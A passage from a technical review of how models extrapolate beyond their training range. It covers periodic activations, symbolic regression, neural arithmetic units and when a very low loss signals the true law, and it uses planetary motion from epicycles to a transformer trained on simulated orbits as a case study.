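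Kang and colleagues used this behaviour to make networks cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than 0. A network that falls back on these constants will therefore decline to answer. It still hasn't learned anything about the unfamiliar input, but the designer's choice of rewards determines how it fails.

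Rocha and colleagues accept this result and limit their claim about ever-growing errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers (which keep internal signals within a fixed range). They add that a constant output can be more dangerous than growing errors, because a plausible average attracts less suspicion than an extreme value. That seems right for forecasts of temperature or demand, but less so when the constant means "don't know".

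### Periodic activation functions

A ReLU network can't continue a wave, since it ends in straight lines, and a tanh network can't either, since it ends in constants. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved both statements for networks of any depth and width. Their remedy was a new activation function called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

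This function rises overall with a regular ripple whose frequency depends on a. They preferred it to a plain sine because sine networks are hard to train. Shifting the input of a sine unit by 2π doesn't change its output, so training can get stuck in many different places.

A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. A Snake network trained on weekly temperatures from the Japanese island of Minamitorishima continued the yearly cycle, while ReLU and tanh networks did not. ReLU and tanh networks trained on 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days predicted a temperature above 39°C twenty days later. The Snake network's predictions stayed in the normal range and placed the daily low at about 4 a.m., although the data contained no measurements between midnight and 8 a.m.

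In all three cases the quantity repeats. Ziyin and colleagues also tried the US stock market, which is much less certain to do so. They trained networks on about 6,300 daily values of the Wilshire 5000 share index from January 1995 to January 2020 and tested them on the next four months. Only the Snake network reached a training loss close to zero, and it also had the lowest test error, 0.0089 against 0.0113 for ReLU and at least 0.0215 for a standard statistical method. When its predictions were extended further, it forecast a recession lasting until early 2022. Ziyin and colleagues suggested that it had learned an economic cycle of eight to ten years.

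The US recession ended in April 2020, and share prices rose strongly through 2021. The network had passed a boundary validation, but the fall in prices during those four months came with the pandemic, which was unrelated to any cycle in the training data. Twenty-five years contain at most about three cycles of that length, which is little evidence that they will recur on schedule.

Even when the data repeat, the network has to learn the period. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any well-behaved periodic function everywhere, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, trained networks on five periods of a signal on each side of zero and tested them on the next five on each side, without supplying the period. The signals' values lay between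 −1 and 1.

| Method | Mean squared error outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Snake with trainable frequencies | 0.391 |
| Snake with fixed frequencies | 0.375 |
| Sine activation | 0.209 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Search over candidate periods | 0.046 to 0.050 |

Training often raised the frequencies in the Snake networks until their ripples fit the training points, which lowers the loss without finding the period. The recurrent network predicts each value from the previous seven, then feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. For the last row, a program trained many small networks, each with a different guess at the period, and kept refining the guesses that gave the lowest validation loss. The program started with a range for the period and the assumption that the signal repeats, but it found the period itself.

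### Does good extrapolation require the exact law?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from results like these. They hold that a model generalises outside its training data only if its representation is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data, meaning that the model's parts and the ways it combines them correspond to those of the process. The two then agree on every input by construction, rather than because the model was fitted over some range. This criterion, which they call exactness at inference, excludes any model that relies on a fitted approximation when it makes a prediction, however the model was found, but it doesn't exclude neural networks as such.

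The criterion explains several successes as well as failures. A ReLU network trained on |x| on both sides of zero extrapolates almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. The training data must also include every corner. A ReLU network could exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of them won't produce the other forty-seven.

In another test the target was 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from the centre. Rocha and colleagues built an ensemble that computed r exactly and fitted only the dependence on r. Its error was 0.049 on data like the training data and 0.046 at unseen angles, but 4.88 at unseen radii, where an ordinary ensemble's error was 2.42. Computing r exactly helped the ensemble extrapolate only to new angles. This suggests checking, before running a model, which predictions depend on a fitted part and whether the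 inputs to that part will leave their training range.

However, the criterion is too strong as a requirement for all useful extrapolation. The straight pieces fitted to x² don't equal x², but they are still accurate just beyond the range. With pieces 0.5 wide, the error beyond x = 3 is (x − 2.5)(x − 3). At x = 3.1 that is 0.06, no worse than the largest error inside the range. It grows to 1.5 at x = 4 and 10.5 at x = 6. Whether the model extrapolates well depends on how far we need to go and how much error we can accept. The recurrent network in the previous table had no period built in, yet its typical error of about 0.27 was much lower than that of the Snake networks. The theorem by Adcock and colleagues about very smooth functions, mentioned at the start, is another counterexample, because it covers approximations that never equal the law.

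Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem and that a highly accurate model can fail it. To refute the criterion, they ask for a fitted model that shows exact agreement even on changes of input chosen to make the model fail. An approximation could hardly meet that standard, so if "generalises" means exact agreement at any distance from the training data, the criterion is nearly true by definition. If it means that the error is small enough for the purpose, the examples above contradict the criterion.

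Exactness matters most when a model's outputs become its next inputs, as in a simulation that runs for many steps. Suppose each step of a fitted model adds an error of at most 0.0001 and multiplies the error from the previous step by 1.5. After 20 steps, the total error can reach 0.66. If each step instead halves the previous error, the total stays below 0.0002 however many steps there are. A formula that is exactly right adds only rounding error at each step.

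## Equation search and the cases where a very low loss reveals the true law

Equation search can sometimes find the exact formula from data alone, and the fitting loss may then drop so low that the modeller can tell the search has succeeded. These cases are the best evidence that a low loss can justify extrapolation, but the same methods sometimes reach an equally low loss with a wrong formula.

### Searching over formulas

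Symbolic regression searches for the form of a curve as well as its constants. The user supplies building blocks such as +, ×, sin and log, and the program combines them into formulas, fits the constants in each and compares the losses.

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, illustrate the advantage with an object that cools to room temperature. By Newton's law of cooling, its temperature at time t is

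T(t) = T_room + (T₀ − T_room)e^(−kt)

A polynomial chosen by BIC and fitted to the first 35 minutes of temperature data was accurate over that period but then predicted temperatures below room temperature. A formula found by PySR, a leading symbolic regression program, extrapolated much better.

Equation search is difficult because the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations. With two inputs, one adjustable constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 36 formulas with one operation, 25,920 with three and about 31 million with five (counting duplicates such as x + y and y + x). Some programs try every short formula. PySR uses genetic programming, which keeps the formulas that fit best, exchanges parts between them and fits the results again. Sparse regression starts from a fixed list of terms and pushes most of their coefficients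 to zero.

### A network built from operations

The equation learner of Martius and Lampert, which found the pendulum's equation in an earlier example, replaces this search with gradual training. Each unit computes a sine, cosine, sigmoid or product of two numbers, or passes a number on unchanged. Each layer applies these operations to weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so a network with only a few nonzero weights can be written as a short formula.

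To get short formulas, Martius and Lampert added a penalty on the weights to the mean squared error:

(1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σ |w|

The penalty pushes unnecessary weights to zero, but it also shrinks the necessary ones, which biases the outputs. Training therefore has three phases. The first quarter has no penalty, so the weights can reach reasonable values. The penalty then applies until 95% of the way through training. In the last phase, the program removes the penalty, holds all weights below 0.001 at zero and lets the others settle at their best-fitting values.

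Training with different settings produces different formulas, so Martius and Lampert ranked the trained networks by validation error and by number of active units, and chose the one with the lowest sum of squared ranks. They reasoned that if cos x and 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 both fit, the cosine is more likely to be the law.

Besides physical systems, they tested three formulas with four inputs:

F-1: y = ⅓ [sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄]

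F-2: y = ⅓ [sin(πx₁) + x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²]

F-3: y = ⅓ [(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

The table gives root-mean-square errors. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and the test inputs extended about twice as far as the training inputs.

| Task | Equation learner, inside | Ordinary network, inside | Equation learner, outside | Ordinary network, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.364 |
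| Robot arm with four joints | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.415 |
| F-1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.920 |
| F-2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.49 |
| F-3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Pendulum on a moving cart | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.195 |

The equation learner extrapolated far better than the ordinary network on the first four tasks. It did little better than the network on F-3 and the cart, although its error inside the training range was again at the noise floor.

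### Division and forty points from outside the range

The cart's equations contain a division, which the 2016 network could not express. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) added division units, but only in the last layer. Division is hard to train because a/b becomes very large as b approaches zero, so these units return zero when the denominator is below a threshold, and the threshold falls during training.

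Training also included "penalty epochs", in which the network receives inputs from the wider region where it will be used, without the correct answers. These epochs penalise denominators below the threshold and outputs with a magnitude above 10, in experiments where the expected outputs were between −3 and 3. This gives the network some information about the region outside the data, in the form of a structural assumption.

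With division available, the median error outside the training range on the cart task fell from 0.17 to 0.06, although one run in ten still did badly. On the formula sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), the new network found the right expression in all ten runs. Every method in that comparison, including an ordinary network, had a noise-level error within the training range.

Sahoo and colleagues also changed how they selected the final model. Ranking models by validation error had exaggerated trivial differences, so they used the errors themselves, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also tried a form of boundary validation with 40 measurements from outside the training range. With those points, counting active units made the selection worse, so they dropped the count. The 40 points were enough to pick the right formula from over a hundred candidates, because wrong formulas usually had much larger errors there.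 In tests on eight randomly generated formulas, the median error outside the training range was 0.04 or less for six formulas with the extra points, but for only three without them.

In a simulated task of swinging up a hanging pole and balancing it upright, the equation learner usually needed only two 20-second recordings of random movements, one for training and one for validation. Although the pole stayed mostly near its hanging position in these recordings, a controller using the learned equations could do the task, while one using an ordinary network could not.

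### Why the loss can split runs into two groups

A wrong formula's expected loss is about σ² + ε², where σ² is the noise variance and ε is the formula's root-mean-square gap from the law over the training range. In a flexible family, ε can be as small as we like, so losses vary continuously and no particular loss shows that the search has found the law. In a restricted family, every wrong form may have an ε much larger than σ. If so, the loss falls to about σ² in runs that find the law and stays well above it in the others. If the data contain no noise, the loss in runs that find the law falls to the level of the computer's rounding error.

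Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity*, give a clear example. They trained models to multiply two numbers between 1 and 2, then tested them on numbers between 2 and 6. One model was a neural multiplication unit:

z = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁)(w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂)

A weight of 1 includes an input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. The unit therefore multiplies exactly when both weights are 1.

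| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error, 1 to 2 | Mean squared error, 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 1 hidden unit | 5 | 0.23 | 190 |
| Ordinary network, 100 hidden units | 401 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 37 |
| Multiplication unit | 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The larger network's typical error is 0.0006 inside the training range but about 6 outside it, where the products average 16. The multiplication unit's loss is seven million times lower than the network's and about the size of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. A modeller who accepted any loss below one in a million would have accepted both models.

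The loss can fall while extrapolation gets worse. In *iNALU*, Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) trained arithmetic units on a summation task. After ten passes through the data, the loss was 6 × 10⁻⁴ and the extrapolation error was 4 × 10¹¹. Five more passes lowered the loss to 8 × 10⁻⁵ but raised the extrapolation error to 9 × 10¹⁴. When those five passes instead included a penalty that pushed the weights towards −1, 0 or 1, the loss fell to 2 × 10⁻¹³ and the extrapolation error to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

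They also used the split between runs while training. Every ten passes, their program checked the loss and restarted with new random weights if the loss had stopped improving while still above a set threshold. This check needs no data from outside the training range. Restarting fixed some runs, but others still failed after nine restarts, especially on division.

### Success rates over many random starts

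Both kinds of unit descend from the neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, which Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. It has one part that adds and subtracts and another that multiplies and divides by adding logarithms. A trainable gate, g, mixes their outputs a and m:

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m

Training should move the gate to 0 or 1, so that the unit performs a single operation.

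Trask and colleagues reported errors as a percentage of an untrained network's error. In one test, the models received their inputs one at a time and had to compute six functions, including sums, products and square roots. Inside the training range, a standard recurrent network and the NALU both had errors of 0.0% on all six. Outside it, the recurrent network's errors were above 95% on all six, while the NALU's were 0.0% on five and above 999% on division. Because errors were reported to one decimal place, an error of 0.0% inside the range could come from either an exact solution or an approximation that would fail outside it.

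These scores also don't show how often training succeeds. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) proposed counting a run as successful if its mean squared error outside the range is below that of a nearly perfect solution, whose weights are off by 0.00001. They trained each model from 100 random starts. The task was to find two particular subsets of 100 input numbers, sum each subset and combine the sums.

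| Model | Multiplication | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| NALU's parts, each trained without the gate | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Units introduced in 2020 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The last row comes from *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020), which introduced the multiplication unit that Mistry and colleagues later tested. Madsen and Johansen found that the NALU's gate settled on one operation more or less at random. If that operation was wrong, training provided no signal to correct it.

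A threshold on the error outside the fitting range is useful for comparing methods on known laws. When the law is unknown, there may be no data outside that range, and the modeller has to judge from the fitting loss.

### How much reaching the floor proves

Let p be the probability that the true form is among the candidates, and q the probability that a wrong form reaches the floor when it is not. If the search always finds the true form when it is there, then

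Pr(true form is among the candidates, given that the loss reached the floor) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 0.3. If a wrong form reaches the floor 2% of the time, reaching it raises the probability that the form is correct to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 96%. If a wrong form reaches the floor half the time, the same loss raises the probability to only 46%.

The search may also miss the true form even when the family contains it. If it finds that form only 31% of the time, as in the multiplication test without the gate, reaching the floor raises the probability that the family contains the true form from 30% to 87%, instead of to 96%. A run that stalls above the floor lowers it only to 23%. Success is therefore much stronger evidence than failure here, so it makes sense to try several random starts before giving up on a family.

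A modeller can't determine q from the loss, but can estimate it by simulating data from laws outside the family, with the same inputs and noise as the real data, and counting how often the search still reaches the floor. The estimate depends on which laws the modeller thinks of trying.

### How wrong formulas reach the floor

Noise and a narrow training range both make q larger. Suppose the law is z = xy, with x and y spread evenly and independently over a range of width w centred on m. The best linear formula, a + bx + cy, differs from the law by (x − m)(y − m), so its mean squared error without noise is w⁴/144. The last column compares this error with 0.0001, the variance of noise with standard deviation 0.01.

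| Range of x and y | Error of the wrong formula | Error divided by noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 69 | 690,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0069 | 69 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.00000069 | 0.007 |

On the narrowest range, the wrong formula's expected loss is only 0.7% above the floor. By the limit given earlier, any test needs at least about 1,560 points to guarantee 95% accuracy in telling the two laws apart. Yet at x = y = 6, the wrong formula gives 12.5 instead of 36.

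Narrow training data can also keep a model from learning the true law, without any noise. None of the models that Madsen and Johansen tested learned multiplication from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. Mistry and colleagues use the product −2 × −1.8 = 3.6 to show one way this can happen. The multiplication unit gives the right answer when both weights are 1, but also when they are −1/6 and −1/2, because 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6. When all the training inputs are similar, training can move toward this second solution. They fixed the problem in their two-input test by multiplying each input by a random factor during training and cancelling the factors in the output. The cancellation is exact for every factor only when the weights are 0 or 1.

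A restricted family of equations helps only if it contains the law. The 2016 equation learner couldn't represent the cart's equations, which need division, but it still fitted the noisy data down to the noise level. Just outside the training range, its error was 0.062, worse than the ordinary network's 0.018. A family with sines and products is more restricted than an ordinary network, but it can still fit data from many laws it doesn't contain.

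F-3 was in the family of formulas the equation learner could express, but in nine of ten runs the learner approximated the term (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) with a product involving x₁ and a cosine. This approximation reached the noise floor inside the training range and failed outside it. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine units, training always found the right formula, and the error outside the range fell from 0.35 to 0.011. Since a cosine is a shifted sine, the cosine units had added no new laws to the family, only more ways to build near-copies of the right one.

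The right formula for F-3 also had fewer active units than the imitation, so the selection rule should have chosen it if a run had found it. For F-2, the rule favoured a wrong formula, in which the network had replaced a product with a combination of two waves. This formula used five active units, while the true one needs at least six. It was accurate across the whole test range, with an error of 0.026, but there is no reason to expect it to stay accurate far beyond that range.

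The number of formulas tried also matters. Suppose each wrong formula has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the floor by coincidence, independently of the others, and p is again 0.3.

| Wrong formulas tried | Chance that at least one reaches the floor | Probability that the true form is among the candidates, once the floor is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 96% |
| 70,000 | 50% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 30% |

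When a search covers a million formulas, reaching the floor does not show that a formula is the true law. About ten wrong formulas would reach it, so even if the true one were among the candidates, someone choosing at random among the best fits would probably miss it. Real formulas are not independent, since many are variants of each other, but a larger search still needs more precise or more widely spread data to support the same conclusion.

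A very low loss is good evidence for a formula when the noise is low, the data cover a wide range, the family of formulas is small and plausibly contains the law, and the search tried few candidates. Meeting one condition especially well can sometimes make up for falling short on another. For example, a low loss found by searching millions of formulas can still be convincing if the data are exact to many digits, because coincidental matches are then extremely rare.

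### Equation discovery in 2026

Researchers disagree about how to test equation-discovery programs. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error outside the training range as a practical sign that a program has found the true formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that this test can miss scientifically important terms. At x = 100, for example, x² and x² + log x differ by less than 0.05%, so even slight noise can hide the difference. They prefer to count how often a program recovers a known formula, allowing for a constant offset or scale factor. A program that tries every short formula recovered all 40 physics equations in a test set from as few as five samples per input dimension. PySR recovered 96.5% of them with five samples per dimension and all of them with 80.

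Language models have made such counts harder to interpret, because they have probably seen the famous equations in their training text. Recognising a law is useful to a scientist, since it raises p before any fitting, but it doesn't test discovery. *SymbolicLM* (2026) describes a language model trained for symbolic regression that recovered more formulas from a set of textbook physics equations than the other methods compared. The 2025 benchmark LLM-SRBench makes recall harder by using rewritten physical laws and new synthetic ones. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that methods correctly recovered less than 10% of the formulas on this benchmark.

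*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) used 109 of the synthetic problems, which concern chemical reactions, population growth, materials under stress and oscillators. In its method, a language model proposes equation forms, a program fits the constants, and the model receives a summary of the errors before proposing more. The table gives the median normalised mean squared error.

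| Method | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one formula without a search | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 2.76 |
| LLM-SR, an earlier search guided by a language model | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Ensemble-SINDy, a form of sparse regression | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻² |
| Cham and colleagues' search | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The method with the lowest error inside the range also had the lowest error outside it. But sparse regression had a lower inside error than LLM-SR and an outside error almost thirty times higher, so inside error is not a reliable way to rank methods that use different families of formulas. The best search's outside error was 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, about 3,000 times its inside error, which suggests that many of its formulas were not exact. They could still be useful, since that outside error corresponds to a typical error below 1% of the spread in the data. The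 study used small, older language models, and stronger ones may do better.

Cham and colleagues also kept up to 24 formulas per problem and used disagreement between them as a warning. They first built fixed-width prediction intervals from errors inside the range, intending them to contain 90% of the true values. Outside the range, these intervals contained at least 88% of the true values on only 58 of the 109 problems. Widening the intervals where the formulas disagreed raised that number to 100 without changing the central predictions. Different formulas can diverge quickly outside the range, unlike the similar networks in many ensembles.

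To make the warning work, they had to override the usual BIC weighting, which put almost all the weight on one formula. With 3,200 data points, a 1% lower loss multiplies a formula's weight by about 9.6 million if the number of constants is the same. That is reasonable if one of the candidates is the true law. If all of them are approximations, BIC still gives nearly all the weight to whichever fits slightly better inside the training range, which hides how much their predictions differ outside it.

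## Planetary motion from Newton's law to a network trained on orbits

Planetary motion is useful for comparing how far models extrapolate, because people have described the same planets in very different ways. Combinations of circles, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network can all closely match the observed positions, but they differ in what else they predict correctly.

### Circles added to circles

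Greek astronomers built the motion of each planet out of uniform circular motions. In the simplest version, the planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one, the deferent. If errors remain, an astronomer can put another circle on the epicycle, then another on that. The position at time t is then

x(t) = Σ ρⱼ cos(Ωⱼt + φⱼ)

y(t) = Σ ρⱼ sin(Ωⱼt + φⱼ)

where each circle has a radius ρⱼ, a speed Ωⱼ and a starting angle φⱼ. As Gallavotti (2008) explains in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, this is the same thing as a Fourier series, which writes a motion as a sum of waves. With enough circles, it can match almost any motion made up of repeating cycles.

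Mars orbits the Sun in an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.093 (a circle has an eccentricity of 0). The Fourier series for this orbit shows how quickly a sum of circular motions converges to it as more circles are added.

| Circles | Typical error, as a share of the orbit's size |
|---|---|
| One circle, centred away from the Sun | 4.7% |
| The same with one epicycle | 0.34% |
| The same with three epicycles | 0.03% |

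A fit like this also predicts where Mars will be in future years, because Mars repeats its motion. The fit assumes this repetition, and the same assumption helped the network that took sin x and cos x as inputs.

The fit is less reliable for anything other than the direction of the planet it was fitted to. Hipparchus described the Moon with one epicycle, which was accurate enough to predict eclipses but gave wrong positions at half moon. Ptolemy corrected those positions with a more elaborate model, but it made the Moon's distance vary by almost a factor of two. The Moon would then look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, and its apparent width doesn't vary that much. This troubled Copernicus, who used a second epicycle instead. Gallavotti judges his directions to be about as precise as Ptolemy's. Observed directions could therefore barely distinguish the two models, although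 they predicted very different distances, which astronomers couldn't yet measure well.

The circles fitted to one planet are also almost no help in predicting another. Knowing every circle for Mars doesn't give the radius, speed or starting angle of any circle for Jupiter, so an astronomer has to observe Jupiter and fit new circles. Gallavotti points out that Greek astronomers relied entirely on observed motions and had no way to consider how a planet would move if its orbit were a different size.

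### One law for every body

Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The form of the law and the value of G are the same for a moon, a planet or a comet, and only the masses, positions and velocities differ.

*Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) starts from Newton's law and derives an orbit as a sum of epicycles. For a single planet, the radius of the first epicycle is half the eccentricity times the size of the orbit, and the same two quantities determine the other radii. Fitting circles freely means adjusting three numbers for each circle, whereas under Newton's law four numbers fix the whole orbit of a planet in a known plane around a star of known mass, however many circles it would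 take to draw it.

The law also connects different planets. For a light planet around a heavy star it implies Kepler's third law,

T = a^(3/2) / M^(1/2)

where T is the orbital period in years, M is the star's mass in units of the Sun's, and a is the size of the orbit in astronomical units (AU), each equal to the Earth's average distance from the Sun. A planet 30 AU from the Sun must take about 164 years to go around, whether or not anyone has seen it.

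Aguilar and colleagues used Kepler's third law to test extrapolation on planets of other stars, with data from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. They fitted the period T as a function of the orbit's size a and the star's mass M for 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their stars, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. Taking logarithms makes the law linear: log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

| Method | Inputs | Error within 0.5 AU | Error beyond 0.5 AU |
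|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | log a and log M | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Sparse regression | log a and log M | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Neural network | log a and log M | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Neural network | a and M | 6.9% | 79.0% |

With logarithms as inputs, the network was almost as accurate as linear regression on the inner planets, but its error on the outer ones was sixteen times larger. The regression found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the true 1.5 and −0.5. Even sixty times further out, at 30 AU, the error in the first exponent would change the predicted period by only about 3%.

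This is a fair comparison of the methods but a weak test of Kepler's law. For many planets in such catalogues, astronomers measured the period and then used the law to calculate the size of the orbit, so the data follow the law partly by construction.

### Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

By the early nineteenth century, Uranus no longer seemed to move as Newton's law required. William Herschel had discovered the planet in 1781, and astronomers then found 17 older observations by people who had mistaken it for a star. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016), an orbit calculated from either the older observations or those after 1781 did not match the other set. The older observations served as a boundary validation backwards in time. The errors grew until about 1800, shrank during the 1820s, almost disappeared around 1830, and were larger than ever by the 1840s.

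Astronomers proposed many explanations, including errors in the old observations, a comet hitting Uranus, a thin medium slowing it down, and a massive moon. The data ruled these out, so either gravity followed a different law that far from the Sun or an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, kept Newton's law and looked for the planet. He subtracted the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, then searched for the orbit of an extra planet that best explained the remaining errors. To make the problem manageable, he started by assuming a distance of 38 AU, based on a rule of thumb about planetary spacing. In August 1846 he published a predicted position of 325°58′, measured as an angle around the Sun. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found the planet from Berlin on the night of 23 September, the day Galle received Le Verrier's letter. Neptune was at 326°57′, about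 one degree from the prediction.

Neptune is about 30 AU from the Sun, so the assumed distance was much less accurate than the predicted direction. Still, fitting circles to the motion of Uranus could not have given the position of another planet. The extrapolation was possible because the law of gravitation that describes the Sun's pull on Uranus also describes the pull of every other body on it.

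### Mercury and the search for Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a second discrepancy, in the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) gives the measured motion as 5,600 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Newton's law accounts for 5,557 of them, leaving 43 unexplained. Most of the 5,557 comes from the slow turning of the Earth's axis, which moves the direction astronomers measure from, and most of the rest comes from the pull of other planets.

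Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked for Uranus and proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which he named Vulcan. No such planet exists, but *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) describes a long search in which professional and amateur astronomers sometimes thought they had seen it. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that it existed, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012).

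In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. It adds to Newton's prediction an advance of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians per orbit, where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the size of the orbit and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew this number, so the theory accommodated it instead of predicting it, but the formula contains no constant that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

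The same formula shows where Newton's law is safe to use. For Uranus, the correction is about 0.002 arcseconds per century, far too small to have caused the errors in its predicted position that led to the discovery of Neptune. For a pair of neutron stars discovered in 1974, which orbit each other about every eight hours, the point of closest approach moves by about 4.2 degrees a year. Newton's law is slightly wrong even where gravity is weak, and the error becomes large where gravity is strong. Someone with data only from the outer planets would have seen no sign of this.

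Mercury's discrepancy was tiny by the usual measure of fit. In a century the planet travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun, so 43 arcseconds is one part in 12.5 million. The discrepancy mattered because it was always in the same direction and grew with time. Suppose an astronomer has 400 measurements spread evenly over a century, with random errors of 40 arcseconds, and the model misses a steady drift that reaches 43 arcseconds by the end. If the astronomer adjusts the planet's starting position so that the errors average zero, the drift raises the root-mean-square error only from 40 to about 42 arcseconds. But a straight line fitted to the errors would have a slope about six times its standard error, which almost never happens by chance.

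A pattern in the errors shows that something is missing, but not what. For both Uranus and Mercury, astronomers could have blamed an unseen body or Newton's law itself. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet both times, and was right only about Uranus. Each proposed planet had to be somewhere in the sky, so astronomers could tell the two cases apart by looking for it.

### A network trained on simulated orbits

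Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

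The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems not in the training data. Compared with a forecast that repeats the last position, their mean squared error was about 6,100 times lower one step ahead and about 1,100 times lower a hundred steps ahead.

They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training briefly on a new task, to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. The orbits were of a kind the network had already seen, so the test was whether its training would carry over to a new quantity. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the rest.

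For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described its outputs. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies. In the formulas below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
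| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its outputs recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the outputs follow it.

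The five formulas in the table are good evidence that the network had no simple law of force. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, because all five describe the outputs of one fine-tuned network. When outputs follow no short formula, a search for one will return a different bad formula each time.

The task was also hard because the positions alone don't determine the force on a light planet, whose mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The training data therefore included two force values from each test system. In principle these are enough, because only the distance changes within a system, and the force at one point gives the force at any other through the ratio of their squared distances. In a variant with two bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, symbolic regression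 still gave a wrong formula, m₁/e^r.

The network could reach a low training loss without representing forces, because continuing a planet's ellipse is enough to predict its next position. Kepler described these paths as ellipses decades before anyone had a law of gravity.

### Changing the network or the test

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a network's design determines which description it learns. They first examined how the original network represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals that started out as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn during training that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. It learned this ordering only roughly, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone 1/r².

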